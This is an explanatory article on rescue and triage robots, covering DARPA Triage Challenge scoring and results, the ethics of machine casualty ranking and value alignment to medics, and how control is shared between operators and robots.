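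The rules have no expectant category and do not consider how much a casualty would benefit from evacuation. DARPA probably chose alertness because a robot can judge it from two metres away and an actor can imitate it. This makes scoring practical, but a robot designed to win would learn to send people like Omar first even when they had almost no chance of surviving.

The definitions also have a gap. "Unresponsive" means neither moving nor making a sound, and "abnormal alertness" means that both movement and speech are abnormal. Someone who twitches but makes no sound fits neither definition, so under the rules as written they have normal alertness. If they cannot walk, they get priority 3, the same as Lena.

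The dead share priority 4 with people who can walk, which is reasonable for transport but makes it very dangerous to label a living casualty deceased. Under the rules, a casualty is deceased if they are unresponsive and their chest is not moving. START and SALT require trying to open the airway first, which a robot that cannot touch anyone cannot do, so a medic should treat any death it reports as provisional.

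### Working with medics

The top four teams from the gates went on to courses where their robots worked with medics. The robots started ten minutes before the medics, who carried phones showing where the casualties were and which ones needed urgent care. Medics could send corrections back to the robots if a team had designed its system to accept them.

Each casualty with life-threatening injuries had a set time after which nobody could save them. DARPA counted a casualty as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat them. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* lists the five parts of the score.

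| Weight | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20% | Severely injured casualties whom medics reached in time |
| 25% | Speed and accuracy in locating casualties |
| 25% | Speed and accuracy in assigning treatment categories |
| 15% | Correct evacuation priorities |
| 15% | Priority 1 casualties chosen for the first evacuation vehicles |

Teams also received a 15-point bonus if their machines ran without manual control at least 60% of the time, for a maximum score of 115.

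Only the first measure approximates lives saved, and it carries less weight than locating or categorising casualties. Suppose 12 casualties will die without treatment. Reaching one of them in time adds 1.7 points, so the autonomy bonus is worth as much as reaching nine. If an operator could help medics reach four more by steering for half the run, the team would gain about 7 points but lose 15. The extra steering would raise the team's total only if it also added more than 8 points on the other measures.

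DARPA had reasons for these weights. The number of people reached in time depends partly on the medics' speed and skill, while the location and category scores isolate what the machines contributed. The bonus also rewards robots that need less supervision, which helps when there are too few responders to give each robot a full-time operator. But who steers the robot makes no difference in itself to the person under the rubble, and operators could control the robots manually for up to 40% of the run without losing any of the bonus.

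The location and category scores leave out casualties who die during the run, so a preventable death lowers the first measure but may hardly affect these two, which are the largest. Teams also had 4 to 12 evacuation seats to fill, and each seat given to a priority 1 casualty earned an equal share of the evacuation points. A seat given to anyone else earned the same as an empty one, so teams should always have filled every seat.

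The final did not include runs by medics without robots, so even a high score would not show how many more people the robots helped medics reach, or whether checking a phone slowed the medics down.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first event, held in Perry, Georgia, had three courses, including a convoy ambush and a battlefield (DARPA, 2024). Chiron came fourth of 11 teams despite losing most of its third run. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, a team from the research organisation Battelle won in both 2024 and 2025, while Maryland's RoboScout rose from third to second and won an award for finding the most casualties.

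The 2025 event was harder, with smoke, darkness and casualties who moved around. Teams searched the site of a mock plane crash and the scene of a night ambush. DARPA (2025) adds that medics and robots worked together there for the first time, in a separate demonstration. These were the leading scores in the main contest:

| Team | One course | Other course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
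| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |

DART won easily overall but came fourth on its weaker course, and UAS-DTU scored more than twice as much on one course as on the other. These swings suggest that two runs are too few to rank systems reliably. Chiron finished sixth of nine, and the bottom two teams scored 36 and 0. It is also hard to judge from the totals how well any team performed, because DARPA published them without the number of casualties or the highest possible score. A team could reach the same total by finding many people and assessing them badly, or by finding fewer and assessing them well.

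RoboScout won the DARPA Triage Challenge final and its $1.5 million grand prize in November 2026, at a training site in College Station, Texas. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes a scenario in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help. RoboScout searched for them with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

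This was much closer to a real disaster than the 20 casualties in Chiron's study, and to win, a system had to find people as well as assess them. But the grand prize went to whichever team won the last round, which had only two teams. RoboScout's victory shows that it scored higher than one other finalist on that course, but not how many of the 54 casualties the robots found, how many they put in the right category, or how many the medics reached in time.

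## Should a robot rank casualties, and by whose values?

The robots in DARPA's final earned points for matching categories that the organisers had set in advance. A fire service that buys such a robot must first decide whether software should rank people at all and, if so, which of the competing triage principles it should apply.

### The case for machine ranking

Speed is the most obvious advantage. At START's usual 30 seconds per casualty, one medic would need 27 minutes to assess the 54 casualties in the 2026 final, not counting the walk between them, while several robots could work at once. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that some decisions must be made within seconds, too quickly for a person to check them. Their example of a hard triage problem is the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert, after which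 one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. A small team of doctors and nurses sorted those people over several hours, so the case shows how badly overloaded medics need help, but it doesn't show that they had no time to check a decision.

Software also applies the same rule to the fiftieth casualty as to the first, whereas people's accuracy with START varies widely. But it repeats its mistakes too. If camera software overlooks bleeding under dark coats, every robot that uses it will do so at every site. However, engineers can find and correct a repeated fault by testing, which is harder when each tired medic errs in a different way.

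The best argument for letting a robot rank casualties is that it can reach people whom medics can't. Without a robot, nobody would assess the woman under the stairs in the closed wing. Suppose medics have time to reach only one of two trapped people, and only one of the two will die without quick treatment. Guessing would send them to the right person half the time, so a robot that chose correctly 60% of the time would save one more life in every ten such cases. But if a paramedic on the spot would choose correctly 75% of the time, following the robot instead would lead to three more deaths in every twenty cases.

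Choosing which casualties must wait also weighs on responders, and a software ranking could ease that burden. But responders who no longer feel responsible for the choice have less reason to check it.

### The case against it

Today's robots have little evidence about each person, since they cannot touch anyone and often miss or misread injuries. Supporters can reply that sensors are improving, and that rescue services could meanwhile use a robot only for the signs it measures well. The other objections would remain even if the sensors were perfect.

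One concern is the loss of human contact. A medic kneeling beside Omar may notice something nobody told her to look for, and Omar, if he can hear, learns that someone has come. A robot need not prevent this, and a paramedic on its video link could even see and speak to him hours before anyone could crawl in. The danger is that rescuers use the robot's ranking in place of a visit, so that the people it ranks last see nobody.

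Another objection is that responders may follow a ranking without examining it. Crisis Response Journal's *Look for the robots, they're coming to the rescue* mentions a mock building fire in which people followed a guide robot even when it made obvious errors. Responders also act on coloured tags and senior colleagues' orders without checking them, but they can ask a colleague what she saw and how sure she was. If a robot gives them only a ranked list of names, they have no such information to question.

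*Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* (2023) argues that autonomous robots cannot yet make moral judgements, and doubts that existing techniques for programming ethical decisions are good enough for fully autonomous rescue work. This objection to robots ranking casualties is weaker when the robot applies a fixed rule, because the people who chose the rule made the moral judgement, as the designers of START did.

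It has more force against language models, whose priorities nobody may have chosen. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined how these models decide which patients need emergency care. On one set of cases, GPT-5-mini missed 58% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred 8% of the other patients. Few doctors would choose that balance. The paper attributes much of a deployed triage tool's unsafe behaviour to the lack of explicit instructions on how to weigh under-triage against over-triage. Plain-language instructions moved the more capable models towards the priorities the researchers specified. A model will therefore rank casualties by some set of values even if its designers specify none, and they have to test it to find out which.

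### What rescue workers and the public think

Some of the most direct evidence from responders comes from TRADR, the European project whose robots inspected buildings after the 2016 earthquake in Italy. *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, 2017) describes workshops in which rescue workers considered which values robots might affect and where those values conflict. Five concerns emerged: safety risks such as malfunctions, worse contact with victims, loss of privacy, unclear responsibility, and false expectations of what robots can do.

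Sending a robot into a dangerous building protects the rescuer, but a medic who sees a casualty only through a robot may find it harder to perform triage, give advice or offer comfort. Even a robot that works perfectly can do harm, because someone lying wounded and alone in the dark may be terrified when it appears.

The need for information conflicts with privacy, because robots record the injured and their homes, as well as the rescuers and their signs of stress. Harbers and colleagues think the benefits of this information in an emergency largely outweigh the harm, as long as professional rescue organisations keep it to themselves and use it only for rescue. Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot acts unsupervised, because the operator, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame another.

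People who overestimate a robot may send it on jobs it cannot do or give a family false hope, while people who underestimate it may not use it at all. For triage, overestimating is probably worse, because an unused robot leaves the medics no worse off than before.

Researchers had written little about these problems. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* cites a scoping review (a survey of what a field has covered) by Battistuzzi and colleagues, which found only six papers that met its criteria. Those papers discuss the workshop concerns as well as fairness, trust and the replacement of human workers.

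Fairness came up most often. In one of the six, Brandão and colleagues imagine a drone that starts each flight from a base in the city centre, where many students live. It finds many people quickly, but most are young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait. Correcting this requires data on who lives where, which creates a privacy risk, and even the drone's route could reveal something about the residents. Too much caution about data is also dangerous. Tanzi and colleagues recall that during the 2005 London bombings, misreadings of the Data Protection Act contributed to a failure to share information, which led to mistakes in the emergency response.

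Trust in a teammate depends partly on being able to predict what they will do. Stormont points out that crews who have trained together can usually anticipate each other's actions, but autonomous systems often surprise even their designers.

Firefighters have raised similar worries about AI advice in general. *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, 2024) reports on three focus groups with 11 members of the Dutch fire services, including incident commanders, firefighters and dispatchers. Two of the groups discussed imagined systems that monitored crews at a tank fire or recommended which resources to send to a chemical spill, then considered versions with more autonomy. Participants feared becoming dependent on the technology, losing control of their decisions and trusting its advice too much. They named no way AI would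 increase their autonomy. The sample was too small to represent the profession, and the study was not about triage, but critics of machine ranking also fear that people will accept its advice without examining it. A Leiden University article (2025) likewise describes many firefighters as sceptical of new technology, and warns that poorly integrated robots could disrupt their work.

Studies of public attitudes to machines making decisions have had mixed results. Smith and colleagues summarise research by Bigman and Gray, who found in 2018 that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked feelings and a full capacity to think and act. Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more willing to delegate a decision to an AI than to another person, because they thought an AI had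 no intentions of its own and would be easier to control. The belief that machines lack an inner life therefore had opposite effects in the two studies. Neither result shows how injured people would feel about being ranked by a robot, and someone ranked last might feel very differently from someone delegating a task.

### Measuring how a medic decides

Someone also has to choose whose judgement the machine should follow when trained medics disagree. DARPA's approach has been to copy the judgement of individuals. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes a programme of the same name, which investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to an AI that is aligned with them, meaning that it tends to choose as that particular person would.

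Researchers first have to measure how the person decides. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave people triage dilemmas, each designed to reveal one decision-making attribute. In one dilemma, participants see two casualties and choose among five courses of action. People who care most about the number of lives saved tend to favour casualties with a good chance of survival, while those who score low on this attribute tend to favour the most critically injured.

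The researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, a curve showing how often the person leans each way. An average would hide too much, because a medic who always compromises can have the same average as one who swings between extremes. The researchers then compared the person's curve with the AI's using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q*, with *M* halfway between them, it is:

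divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

With this logarithm, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a medic chooses to save the larger number in eight dilemmas out of ten, a program that does so in seven has a divergence of 0.01 from the medic, and one that does so in two has a divergence of 0.28.

### Fitting a machine to the medic

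The programme's teams built two kinds of AI to imitate these profiles. One looks up earlier decisions that people with a similar profile made about similar casualties, and adapts them. The other uses a language model with written instructions.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tests the language-model approach on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for one's current patient, maximising the benefit to the group, and moral desert (favouring people who have behaved well). In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), the more seriously injured casualty is a thief. Without special instructions, the program treats the thief first because of those injuries. A program set to value moral desert highly should be more inclined to make the thief wait.

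Hu and colleagues described an attribute to the model and told it to decide as someone high or low in that attribute would. To make the answers more stable, they asked five times with each description. When the target was "high", each answer to the "high" prompt counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer to the "low" prompt counted as a vote against it. With the best model, the share of answers that matched the target rose from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. Another model, Falcon-7B, barely improved overall and got worse at high targets.

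Those models are now old, but imitating several attributes at once remained difficult in later work. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tested steering methods on general questions instead of triage and found that accuracy was lower when the target combined more attributes. It also found that unsteered models tended towards high moral values.

All these scores measure only whether the program's choice matched the label or profile, so a program that matched a medic's choices perfectly would also repeat her mistakes.

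### Do people delegate to a machine like themselves?

The early results were mixed. In a trial with 32 military and civilian medical staff, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They used about 12 dilemmas per attribute, but their preliminary work had suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

They then repeated the experiment with clearer dilemmas, adding scores for the severity of each casualty's injuries. This time, alignment on the priority given to saving the most lives predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for the priority given to survivors' future quality of life were weak. The researchers then devised a new way of scoring the answers, and when they applied it to the same data, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but changing the scoring after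 a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needed confirming with new participants.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, provide a stronger test, with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and four attributes:

- how far a medic favours casualties who were not to blame for what happened
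- how far a medic favours members of their own unit
- how much weight a medic gives to their own safety
- whether a medic prefers to search for more casualties or stay with the current one

The participants trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own. The correlation was 0.23 when the AI imitated several attributes together, meaning alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an aligned AI and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, so a small difference in trust can still determine which AI people choose.

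Both options in that choice were AIs, so the 85% shows which one the medics preferred, not how often they would hand over a decision they could make themselves.

The effect also appears in people without medical training. Smith and colleagues showed 263 civilians triage decisions that either matched or contradicted their own earlier choices in similar cases. A match raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Their figures don't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. The differences were too small to separate from chance and, if anything, explanations had more effect when people disagreed.

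British researchers have since tried the method. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes trials at two military sites in October 2025. Researchers measured medics' attributes on a computer and in virtual reality, then showed them decisions said to come from a lead medic, who was either similar to them or not. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. The account, dated March 2026, gives no results.

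The American programme has widened its scope. In 2022, DARPA planned to follow small-unit triage with mass-casualty triage. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a contractor on the programme, describes a second phase that began in April 2025. This phase extends the methods to cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions without a human checking each one.

### Whose values should it copy?

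Copying the judgment of the medic who uses the machine has a practical advantage, because the medic may not use a ranking that seems alien. This approach also suits decisions that protocols leave open, such as how poor someone's chances of survival must be before SALT's "expectant" category applies.

But a medic's trust in a robot is a poor measure of how well it triages. A medic who favours her own unit may well trust a machine that does the same, even though the Geneva Conventions forbid such favouritism. Triage should not depend on who was to blame for the incident either. Researchers can usefully measure these tendencies to warn medics about them, but a rescue robot should not reproduce them.

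Copying individuals also gives up much of the consistency that made machine ranking attractive. If one paramedic wants to save the most lives and another the most years of life, Ruth gets the ambulance on the first paramedic's shift and Lena gets it on the second's, though neither casualty can choose who is on duty.

Combining the medics' views by majority vote may produce no ranking at all. Suppose three of them disagree as follows.

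| Medic's principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Ruth | Lena | Omar |
| Treat the greatest need first | Omar | Ruth | Lena |
| Treat people under 40 first, starting with the likeliest to survive | Lena | Omar | Ruth |

Two of the three put Ruth ahead of Lena, two put Lena ahead of Omar, and two put Omar ahead of Ruth. Whoever goes first, a majority ranks someone else higher. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Averaging scores would break the cycle but bring back the question of how much each principle should count.

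The better source of values for ranking casualties is a public rule that the emergency service and its medical authorities adopt before the incident, after hearing from the people it would affect. This fits the World Medical Association's demand for open and defensible principles. The rule will not remove disagreement, but where it leaves room for judgement, the software could show the medic how different principles would change the order of casualties.

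### Three designs

A robot can report its findings, propose a ranking or act on the ranking itself.

The robot could report only its findings. It might tell the medic that Ruth is breathing 36 times a minute and answering questions, and that Omar is breathing eight times a minute and not responding. The medic then decides who goes first and can ask for another look. This keeps the value judgement with a person, but reading 54 such reports at ten seconds each would take nine minutes.

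Even this robot can influence priorities. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in another paper from Battistuzzi and colleagues' review, point out that the order in which a robot reports victims to rescuers can be unfair. A medic facing a long list will probably start at the top. Designers should therefore choose the order deliberately, whether by location, time of discovery or an urgent sign such as heavy bleeding, and state it on the screen.

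A robot that proposes a ranking saves the medic most of that reading. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* describes a system, entered in DARPA's contest, that is meant to support expert responders and keep a human in the loop. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the human checks. A medic who checks only the top five casualties will catch people ranked too high but miss a bleeding man ranked fiftieth. Someone also needs to check a sample from the bottom of the list, and the screen should separate what the robot observed from what it inferred.

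Having a medic check the robot's choice is worthwhile only if the check raises a casualty's chance of survival by more than the delay lowers it. As an invented example, suppose the robot chooses wrongly 30% of the time, each wrong choice lowers a casualty's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, and each minute of waiting lowers it by one point. A medic who catches half the errors raises the chance of survival by 4.5 points on average, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than four and a half minutes. A medic who approves almost everything and catches only a tenth of the errors raises it by 0.9 points, so a check that takes a minute or more does more harm than good.

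The same calculation supports letting a robot act alone when the delay would be very long and the action is easy to reverse. In the basement, with no radio contact, the robot may have to choose between staying with one casualty and looking for others. Waiting for instructions means staying, so the robot cannot avoid setting a priority. A rule the service has approved beforehand is better than whatever the software does by default.

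Sending the only ambulance is different, since a wrong choice could be fatal and a medic can usually check it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh how far an AI shares the user's values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. Trusting an AI with every kind of problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its knowledge. A robot that gets half its findings wrong falls far short of the second requirement, so for now it should propose who gets the ambulance only to a medic who has time to disagree.

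## How should control be divided between operator and robot?

Even if a medic makes every decision about casualties, a person or software still has to control each movement as the robot drives, climbs and opens doors. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, tested ways of sharing that work. In the most successful teams, software kept the robot balanced and planned its steps. Their operators pointed out relevant objects and watched for problems, but also made serious mistakes.

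### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA started the Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima disaster. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) calls the robots' efforts at Fukushima largely ineffectual, a harsher judgment than Murphy's. DARPA wanted ground robots that could work in buildings made for people and use people's tools, with only occasional instructions from an operator.

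Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a small utility vehicle, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four stairs. Each task earned one point, and the time of the last point broke ties. Every team had two runs and kept the better score. Operators could not see the robot directly, and DARPA degraded their radio link during the indoor tasks. The robots had no safety ropes, and a team that stepped in to lift or move its robot had to wait at least ten minutes before continuing.

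Seven teams scored seven points or more:

| Team | Points | Time of last point (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |

Critics thought DARPA had made the course too easy. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, the robots started in the vehicle, teams had modified all but one of the vehicles, and no rubble lay between the vehicle and the door. Even so, the winner took about 20 times as long as a person of ordinary fitness, who could finish the course in about two minutes in informal tests. Robots fell 26 times over the two days, and only Tartan Rescue's got up and carried on without help.

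Robots have improved a great deal since the contest, but people still make mistakes under pressure, so its lessons about operators are more useful today than its lessons about machines.

### Operator errors and robot errors

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers concluded that operator errors explained a large share of the failures, but they gave no percentages because they did not compare the number of operator errors with the number of robot errors. They relied on voluntary reports and had competed themselves, as part of WPI-CMU.

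The robots also failed in many ways. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that extensive testing had missed, one of which helped cause a fall on the stairs. Another team's robot fell while coming off the rubble, after its software's estimate of the ground height was off by four centimetres. KAIST, the eventual winner, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. When robots fell, they had often pushed or pulled themselves over rather than been knocked over.

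Rushing seems to have been a bigger problem for the operators than for the robots. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but operators who tried to save time made mistakes. WPI-CMU deliberately went slowly, allowing four seconds for each step. The team reports in *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) that it was the only one to try every task over the two days without a fall or anyone having to move the robot by hand.

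A robot's shape also affects how much its operator has to worry about. In a book edited by Spenko and colleagues, Norton and colleagues compared robots that had to balance with robots that could rest on a stable base of wheels, tracks or several limbs. The balancing robots failed in 20% of their attempts at the door task, compared with 2% for the stable ones. Two of the stable robots still scored no points.

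### What the best teams left to people

Every robot in the finals was partly autonomous and partly controlled by an operator. To have the robot turn a valve, an operator typically marked the valve on a camera image. Software then worked out the valve's exact position and size and planned how the robot should reach for it. Software also kept the robot balanced and planned its steps, which the operator could correct before the robot took them. Norton and colleagues think this division makes good use of both, because software performs known tasks well and people are good at specifying what is different about the current situation.

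Some operators placed a virtual model of a valve in a 3D scan of the scene. IHMC's robot could then turn the valve even when few new pictures were getting through. The method failed when the robot's position in the scan was wrong, because the robot would close its hand beside the valve.

WPI-CMU divided the driving differently, with operators steering and software maintaining the speed they chose. The operators could steer well even when the pictures arrived late, but they found it hard to control the speed by telling the robot to press the accelerator. Because the operator and the software controlled different parts of the task, neither had to take over from the other.

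Skilled operators could make up for limited autonomy. NimbRo, a German team, was the fastest of the four that finished with seven points, and The Robot Report describes nine people controlling its robot during different tasks. But *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports the team's concern that if a single specialist fell ill, the crew would be severely limited in what it could do. DARPA set no limit on the number of operators, but few fire services could send nine trained people with every robot.

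### Setting goals and taking over

In the simplest arrangement, the operator sets a goal and the robot works out how to reach it. This leaves the operator free to study the pictures for signs of a person. The robot can also watch for hazards where the operator is not looking. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes a contest for remotely operated robots in which an operator without this help reversed, unaware of boulders behind, and the robot flipped over.

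A robot can also misjudge its surroundings, so many systems let one side take over from the other. WPI-CMU's software could freeze the robot when a fall looked likely. It did this by tracking the capture point, which is the spot on the ground where the robot would have to step to come to rest. If the robot's centre of mass is at position *x* and height *z*, and is moving at speed *v*, then:

capture point = *x* + *v*√(*z*/*g*)

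Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The engineers then added a correction of *Fz*/(*mg*) for any outside force *F* on a robot of mass *m*.

Suppose a 100-kilogram robot is cutting a wall. Its centre of mass is one metre up, directly above the middle of its feet, and is drifting backwards at 0.2 metres per second. The capture point is 6.4 centimetres behind the middle. The drill then sticks and pushes the robot back with a force of 50 newtons, which moves the capture point another 5.1 centimetres back, to 11.5. If the safe area ends 10 centimetres back, the software freezes the robot. Without the correction for the drill's force, it would have treated the robot as safe.

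Something similar happened on the second day of the finals, when a forearm failed, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing WPI-CMU's robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator then recovered it. On the first day, people rather than software had noticed that one foot had come down across two concrete blocks. They stopped the robot and planned a way out.

IHMC added a warning beep that sounded when the capture point was about two centimetres off and became more frequent as the error grew. This gave the operator a chance to act before the software stopped the arms at four centimetres. Atkeson and colleagues report that the warning and automatic stop greatly reduced the demands on the operator's attention, because the operator no longer had to triple-check each movement for collisions.

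Operators also must judge when to step in. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) includes comments from operators in 16 search missions modelled on DARPA's underground contest. They sometimes let the robots try a difficult situation before helping. One operator wanted the display to show which areas might be dangerous for a robot, since an operator can't protect a robot from a hazard that neither of them has recognised.

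Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested who should switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving. Operators navigated better when they could switch modes than when they had only one. In a simulated course, letting the software switch modes too improved their navigation further, helped them perform better on a demanding second task and reduced their workload. But in a trial with a real robot, operators and software conflicted over control. One remedy would be to keep the operator's choice of mode for a set time unless a collision is imminent.

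A poor signal is another reason to let software take over early. If the video arrives two seconds late and the robot is moving at half a metre per second, the robot will have travelled a metre before the operator sees a hazard.

### Blending commands

Software can also combine the two sides' commands continuously, using the formula:

*u* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *ar*

Here *h* is the operator's command, *r* is the command the robot's software proposes, *u* is what the robot does, and *a* is the software's share of control, from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.5 and the operator steers 10 degrees to the right while the software proposes 20, the robot turns 15 degrees to the right. Blending the commands this way can smooth out a shaky hand or a slightly misjudged turn.

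Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the division of control should depend on the situation, including how confident the robot is in its prediction of what the user wants.

Blending can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. Suppose a slab lies directly ahead of the robot, which must turn at least 20 degrees to either side to miss it. The operator steers 30 degrees left and the software proposes 30 degrees right. Counting left as negative, with *a* at 0.5:

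*u* = 0.5 × (−30°) + 0.5 × 30° = 0°

The robot drives straight into the slab. Other values of *a* do not help much, because the robot turns less than 20 degrees, too little to miss the slab, unless one side has nearly all the control (*a* below about 0.17 or above about 0.83). An operator who sees the robot heading for the slab will probably steer harder. With equal shares, though, the operator would need to steer 70 degrees left to turn the robot by 20.

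The formula is safe only when every command between the two proposed commands is safe, so the software should decide which way to go before blending. If the operator is steering left, the software can look for the best route on that side, perhaps at 25 degrees. Any mixture of 25 and 30 degrees left then misses the slab. If the left side is blocked, the software should stop and show the operator why, because no mixture of the two commands will do what the operator intended.

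Commands that cannot be averaged need the same treatment. If one command is to stay with the woman under the stairs and another is to search the basement, driving slowly away from her would serve neither purpose.

### Trusting the robot too much

Sharing control works only if people step in when the robot is wrong, and they may not. The best-known evidence is the mock building fire mentioned earlier, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Each participant followed a guide robot in an ordinary task, and then the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes before. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

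In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), by contrast, Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that people's reported trust in a guide robot in a virtual maze fell by about half after it performed poorly, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. People may react differently when they can smell smoke, or they may have found the physical robot more convincing. Volunteers in an experiment may also assume that nobody will let them come to harm, which would make them more willing to follow a bad guide.

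The participants were members of the public escaping from a building, so the results do not show how trained operators would behave. Operators know more about the robot and usually have other information to compare with its advice. But they are also under time pressure, and after watching a robot handle 20 doorways correctly, they have little reason to look closely at the next one.

### Working with a search dog

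Rescuers have long worked with search dogs, which act partly on their own. Rescue managers at the World Trade Center classified the robots as canine teams. *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, by Mott and Williams, presents accounts from three volunteer handlers in mountain rescue teams of how they share decisions with their dogs.

A good handler lets the dog lead most of the time, because dogs can follow scents that people cannot detect. The handler takes over when the dog cannot understand something important, such as lightning, a helicopter or a change in the team's plan. One handler warned against directing the dog every few seconds.

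This gives a more useful rule than a fixed share of control. The partner with the better information should lead until something comes up that it cannot take into account. A robot with a laser scanner can choose its own path around a pile of bricks in the dark, but it should hand over control when the operator learns from a neighbour that the basement has a second entrance, or when the safety officer closes the wing.

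The handlers' usual mistake was trusting their dogs too little. One said that when his team failed to find someone, nine times out of ten it was because the handler had not trusted the dog. People in the mock fire instead trusted their guide too much. Both groups had trouble judging when their guide was reliable.

Handlers learn this through practice searches in which neither they nor the tester knows where the person is hiding. If anyone present knew, the handler might pick up hints from them and credit the dog with the find. Handlers also learn which conditions make a dog less reliable, such as hot, dry afternoons, when scent rises and is hard to follow. Robot operators could train in the same way and learn, for example, that a thermal camera is of little use over hot rubble. Demonstrations are a poor substitute. One handler said he was impressed by drones at a demonstration, but people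 gave up on them after several disappointing searches. He also suspected that commanders would believe a robot's report more readily than a dog's.

Three handlers from one region are too few to represent their field, and the comparison between dogs and robots has limits. An experienced handler can tell from a dog's posture when it has lost the scent; one dog used to sit down and wait for the wind to change. A robot may drive just as smoothly when its position estimate is wrong, so its designers have to build in some visible sign of uncertainty. Handlers also spend years with one animal, while an operator may use a robot for the first time at the disaster.

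### Directing several robots

The more a robot can do alone, the more robots one person can direct. If a robot works for eight minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes of the operator's time, one operator can in theory look after five robots. In practice, requests are not evenly spaced. If an aftershock stops all five robots at once, the last to get help, which may be the one beside a casualty, waits eight minutes.

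Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a much larger group in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In military exercises at urban training sites, one commander directed about 100 ground and aerial robots. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The commander belonged to the team that had developed the system, so an ordinary firefighter might not cope as well. In a real search, each new clue could also mean redirecting several robots at once.

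### Giving orders in plain language

Language models offer a way to redirect robots without setting a route for each one. The operator says what is needed, and the model turns it into steps that the robot's other software can carry out. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that the highest level of autonomy anyone could have expected in the 2015 finals was a robot that could obey an order to turn a particular valve, and no robot there came close. Such a robot would have needed a map showing where the valve was, a library of ways to turn different valves, and a method for choosing and adapting the right one.

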